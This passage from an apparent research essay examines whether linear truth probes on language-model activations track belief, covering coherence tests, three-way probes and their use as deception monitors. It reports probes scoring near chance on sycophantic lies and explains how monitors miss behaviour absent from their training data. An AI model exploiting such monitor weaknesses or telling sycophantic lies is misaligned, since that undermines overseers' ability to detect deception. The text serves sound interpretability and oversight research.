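*Use* means that the model should rely on the state "in a role appropriate for belief", which requires more than an effect on whether it outputs the word "TRUE". Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. The effect is usually harder to predict than this, because it also depends on what the model is trying to do. Having more true beliefs would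 help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to inform, but the two would write different things.

Harding's information criterion corresponds to accuracy, and the two use criteria are close. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant for truth, since anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one. Existing probe results meet these standards unevenly:

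| Criterion | Probe result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or information | AUROC above 0.95 within each of Ying and colleagues' datasets | Met |
| Coherence | Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy on common facts to 40–60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added negations | Failed |
| Uniformity | Probes transferred between five kinds of truth but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies | Partly met |
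| Use | A direction found with statements about cities changed how Llama 2 labelled translations | Met for one task |
| Possible misrepresentation | Lu's probes ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected | Suggestive, since it is unclear whether the endorsement depended on the signal |

### Tracking truth as a means to an end

Some critics think language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein, repeating an argument from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about at least some things. Distinguishing true statements from false ones may similarly help a model predict text, as it did for the one-layer toy model that learned to make this distinction.

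But people also write fiction, propaganda and honest mistakes, and to predict these a model has to track what the author would say. Models may track both this and what is true. When Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play historical characters, they trained a truth probe and a second probe to separate falsehoods people of the time believed from those they rejected. The second probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's.

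The argument about goals therefore removes an objection but does not show that any model represents truth. Whether any model does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

### Whether the scores obey logic

Coherence tests can help separate truth from a correlate such as how common a claim is. "Paris is in France and helium is a gas" is true because both parts are true, though hardly anyone has written it. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth, because "true in the world of a certain novel" can obey the same logic.

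*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes transferred to negated sentences, and counted any AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, as success. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the chat version of the 70B model.

Even a perfect AUROC on both sets wouldn't establish coherence. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

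| Claim | Affirmative | Negated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

The true sentence scores higher than the false one in both columns, so the AUROC is 1 for affirmative and for negated sentences. But the scores for each claim and its negation should add up to 1, and here they add up to more. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four sentences as true.

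The same paper took probes trained on single facts and tested them on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above 0.5 AUROC, and "and" was easier than "or" on three of the topics. But a probe that ignores the connective and only counts how many of the two parts are true would rank the sentences perfectly in both cases. True "and" sentences would score 2 and false ones 0 or 1, while true "or" sentences would score 1 or 2 and false ones 0. A better test would compare "and" with "or" for the same two facts when only one of them is true. Only the "or" sentence is then true, but the counting probe would give both the same score.

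Coherent scores should also respect entailment. *Truth-value judgment in language models* identifies two coherent ways to respond when a text affirms or denies a premise, such as that December falls in winter in New York. The scores might follow the text, in which case denying the premise should lower the score of a conclusion that it supports. Or they might follow what the model learned about New York in training, in which case affirming or denying the premise should make no difference.

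The mass-mean probe gave supported conclusions lower scores after a denied premise, which fits the first pattern. Both patterns require the score to stay the same after an unrelated premise or one made of random letters, but such premises often changed the score.

The paper concludes that a probe with incoherent scores hasn't revealed the model's beliefs, which seems too strict when the incoherence is small. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can really hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities, and that people often do. This defense is less convincing when a score changes after a string of random letters.

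### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes can only place a statement between "true" and "false". A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't decode the activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested what happens when a model has no information about the answer. They gave 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

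Probes trained only on true and false statements frequently labelled invented statements true or false with confidence, even when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the probes abstain. Their own method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their scores. It classified statements better, including those on topics outside its training data.

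They also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. The directions of the "true" and "false" probes had an effective rank of 1.93, close to the maximum of 2; a single shared axis would give 1. But this could result from how they trained the probes. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The "true" probe has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, and the direction that does this with the widest margin is (1, −1). For the "false" probe, it is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so their effective rank is 2 even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this example.

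The "neither" signal is also ambiguous. Activations clearly differ for statements about invented things, but the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names instead of the lack of a truth value. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, therefore added familiar fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They put 100 fictional or invented statements in a prompt and asked 21 models whether real facts were true, false or neither. Invented statements generally made the models give up more of the facts they had previously called true than fictional statements did, often more than half.

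In a parallel experiment on activations, Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled "true". This changes the probe but not the model, so it mainly measures how close those statements lie to true ones. The prompting results are more informative about the models. They suggest that models don't treat all statements without a real-world truth value alike, and that familiarity matters.

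A three-way probe also allows a stricter test of coherence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied sAwMIL to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They probed a claim P, another claim x, and the sentence "Given x, P". In the logic they used, that sentence is true only if P is true and x isn't false, so its probability of being true can't exceed P's. Similar limits apply to "false" and "neither".

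The scores rarely met all the limits exactly, but making them coherent typically required changing each probability by only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the topic. This is weaker evidence about the models than it looks, because the probe's training labels for "Given x, P" came from the same logic. Any probe that reproduced those labels accurately would also be nearly coherent.

Their test against behaviour is more convincing. They took the other claims x that the model doesn't reject, and defined the stability of a believed claim P as the share of them for which "Given x, P" still scores above a threshold. They then compared claims with similar scores on their own. In 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the less stable claims moved more when someone repeatedly challenged the model in conversation. The probe's labels included no information about these conversations. However,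 obscure facts might be both less stable and easier to argue away, so the result doesn't establish that the model uses the relations between its beliefs.

### Prediction without representation

A developer who wants to catch false answers might reply that none of this matters if the probe's predictions are right. Engineers who build brain–machine interfaces take this attitude when they decode brain signals to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie and colleagues observe that these engineers pay little attention to whether their decoder resembles anything in the brain and draw no conclusions about what the signals do there. Ritchie and colleagues use the comparison to criticise neuroscientists who do draw such conclusions from decoding, but it also shows that a decoder can be useful even when no one draws such conclusions from it.

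*Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests one such use for truth probes, in which a model answers questions and only the answers that a probe scores as correct are kept. A developer can check a sample by hand to measure how much the filter helps. If later questions resemble the sample, it doesn't matter whether the probe detects truth, familiarity or the difficulty of the question. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust a system without looking inside it, for example if it estimates its own uncertainty reliably.

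The comparison with brain–machine interfaces fails when nobody can check the answers. A person using such an interface can see when the cursor moves the wrong way, and engineers can retrain the decoder. Developers want a deception monitor partly because they won't always know the right answer, and because a model may behave in ways their training data didn't include. The probes that scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies would have looked excellent to a developer who tested them only on plain facts.

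More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a probe that tracked "true and easy to verify online" would be right about every fact a developer could look up but could fail on a claim about an unpublished experiment. To trust the probe on such claims, the developer needs a reason to think that it still detects the same signal and that the signal still correlates with truth, and both judgments depend on knowing what the probe measures.

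A monitor doesn't have to meet every philosophical standard. One that scores only single claims doesn't need to treat "and" and "or" consistently, and a developer can use evidence about which variable it tracks without deciding whether the model really has beliefs. Meeting the standards also wouldn't guarantee a good monitor, because a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly would miss every falsehood the model believed. Further training can also move the signal, as Ying and colleagues found when they compared base and chat models, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

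Coherence is useful even to a developer with no interest in beliefs, because testing it doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd, so a probe's scores for the two claims should add up to about 1. A developer can run the same check on the questions a monitor is used for. If the scores add up to 1.5, that suggests they aren't probabilities of truth on those questions. A sum of 1 is only weak evidence that they are, because a probe that gave every statement 0.5 would also pass.
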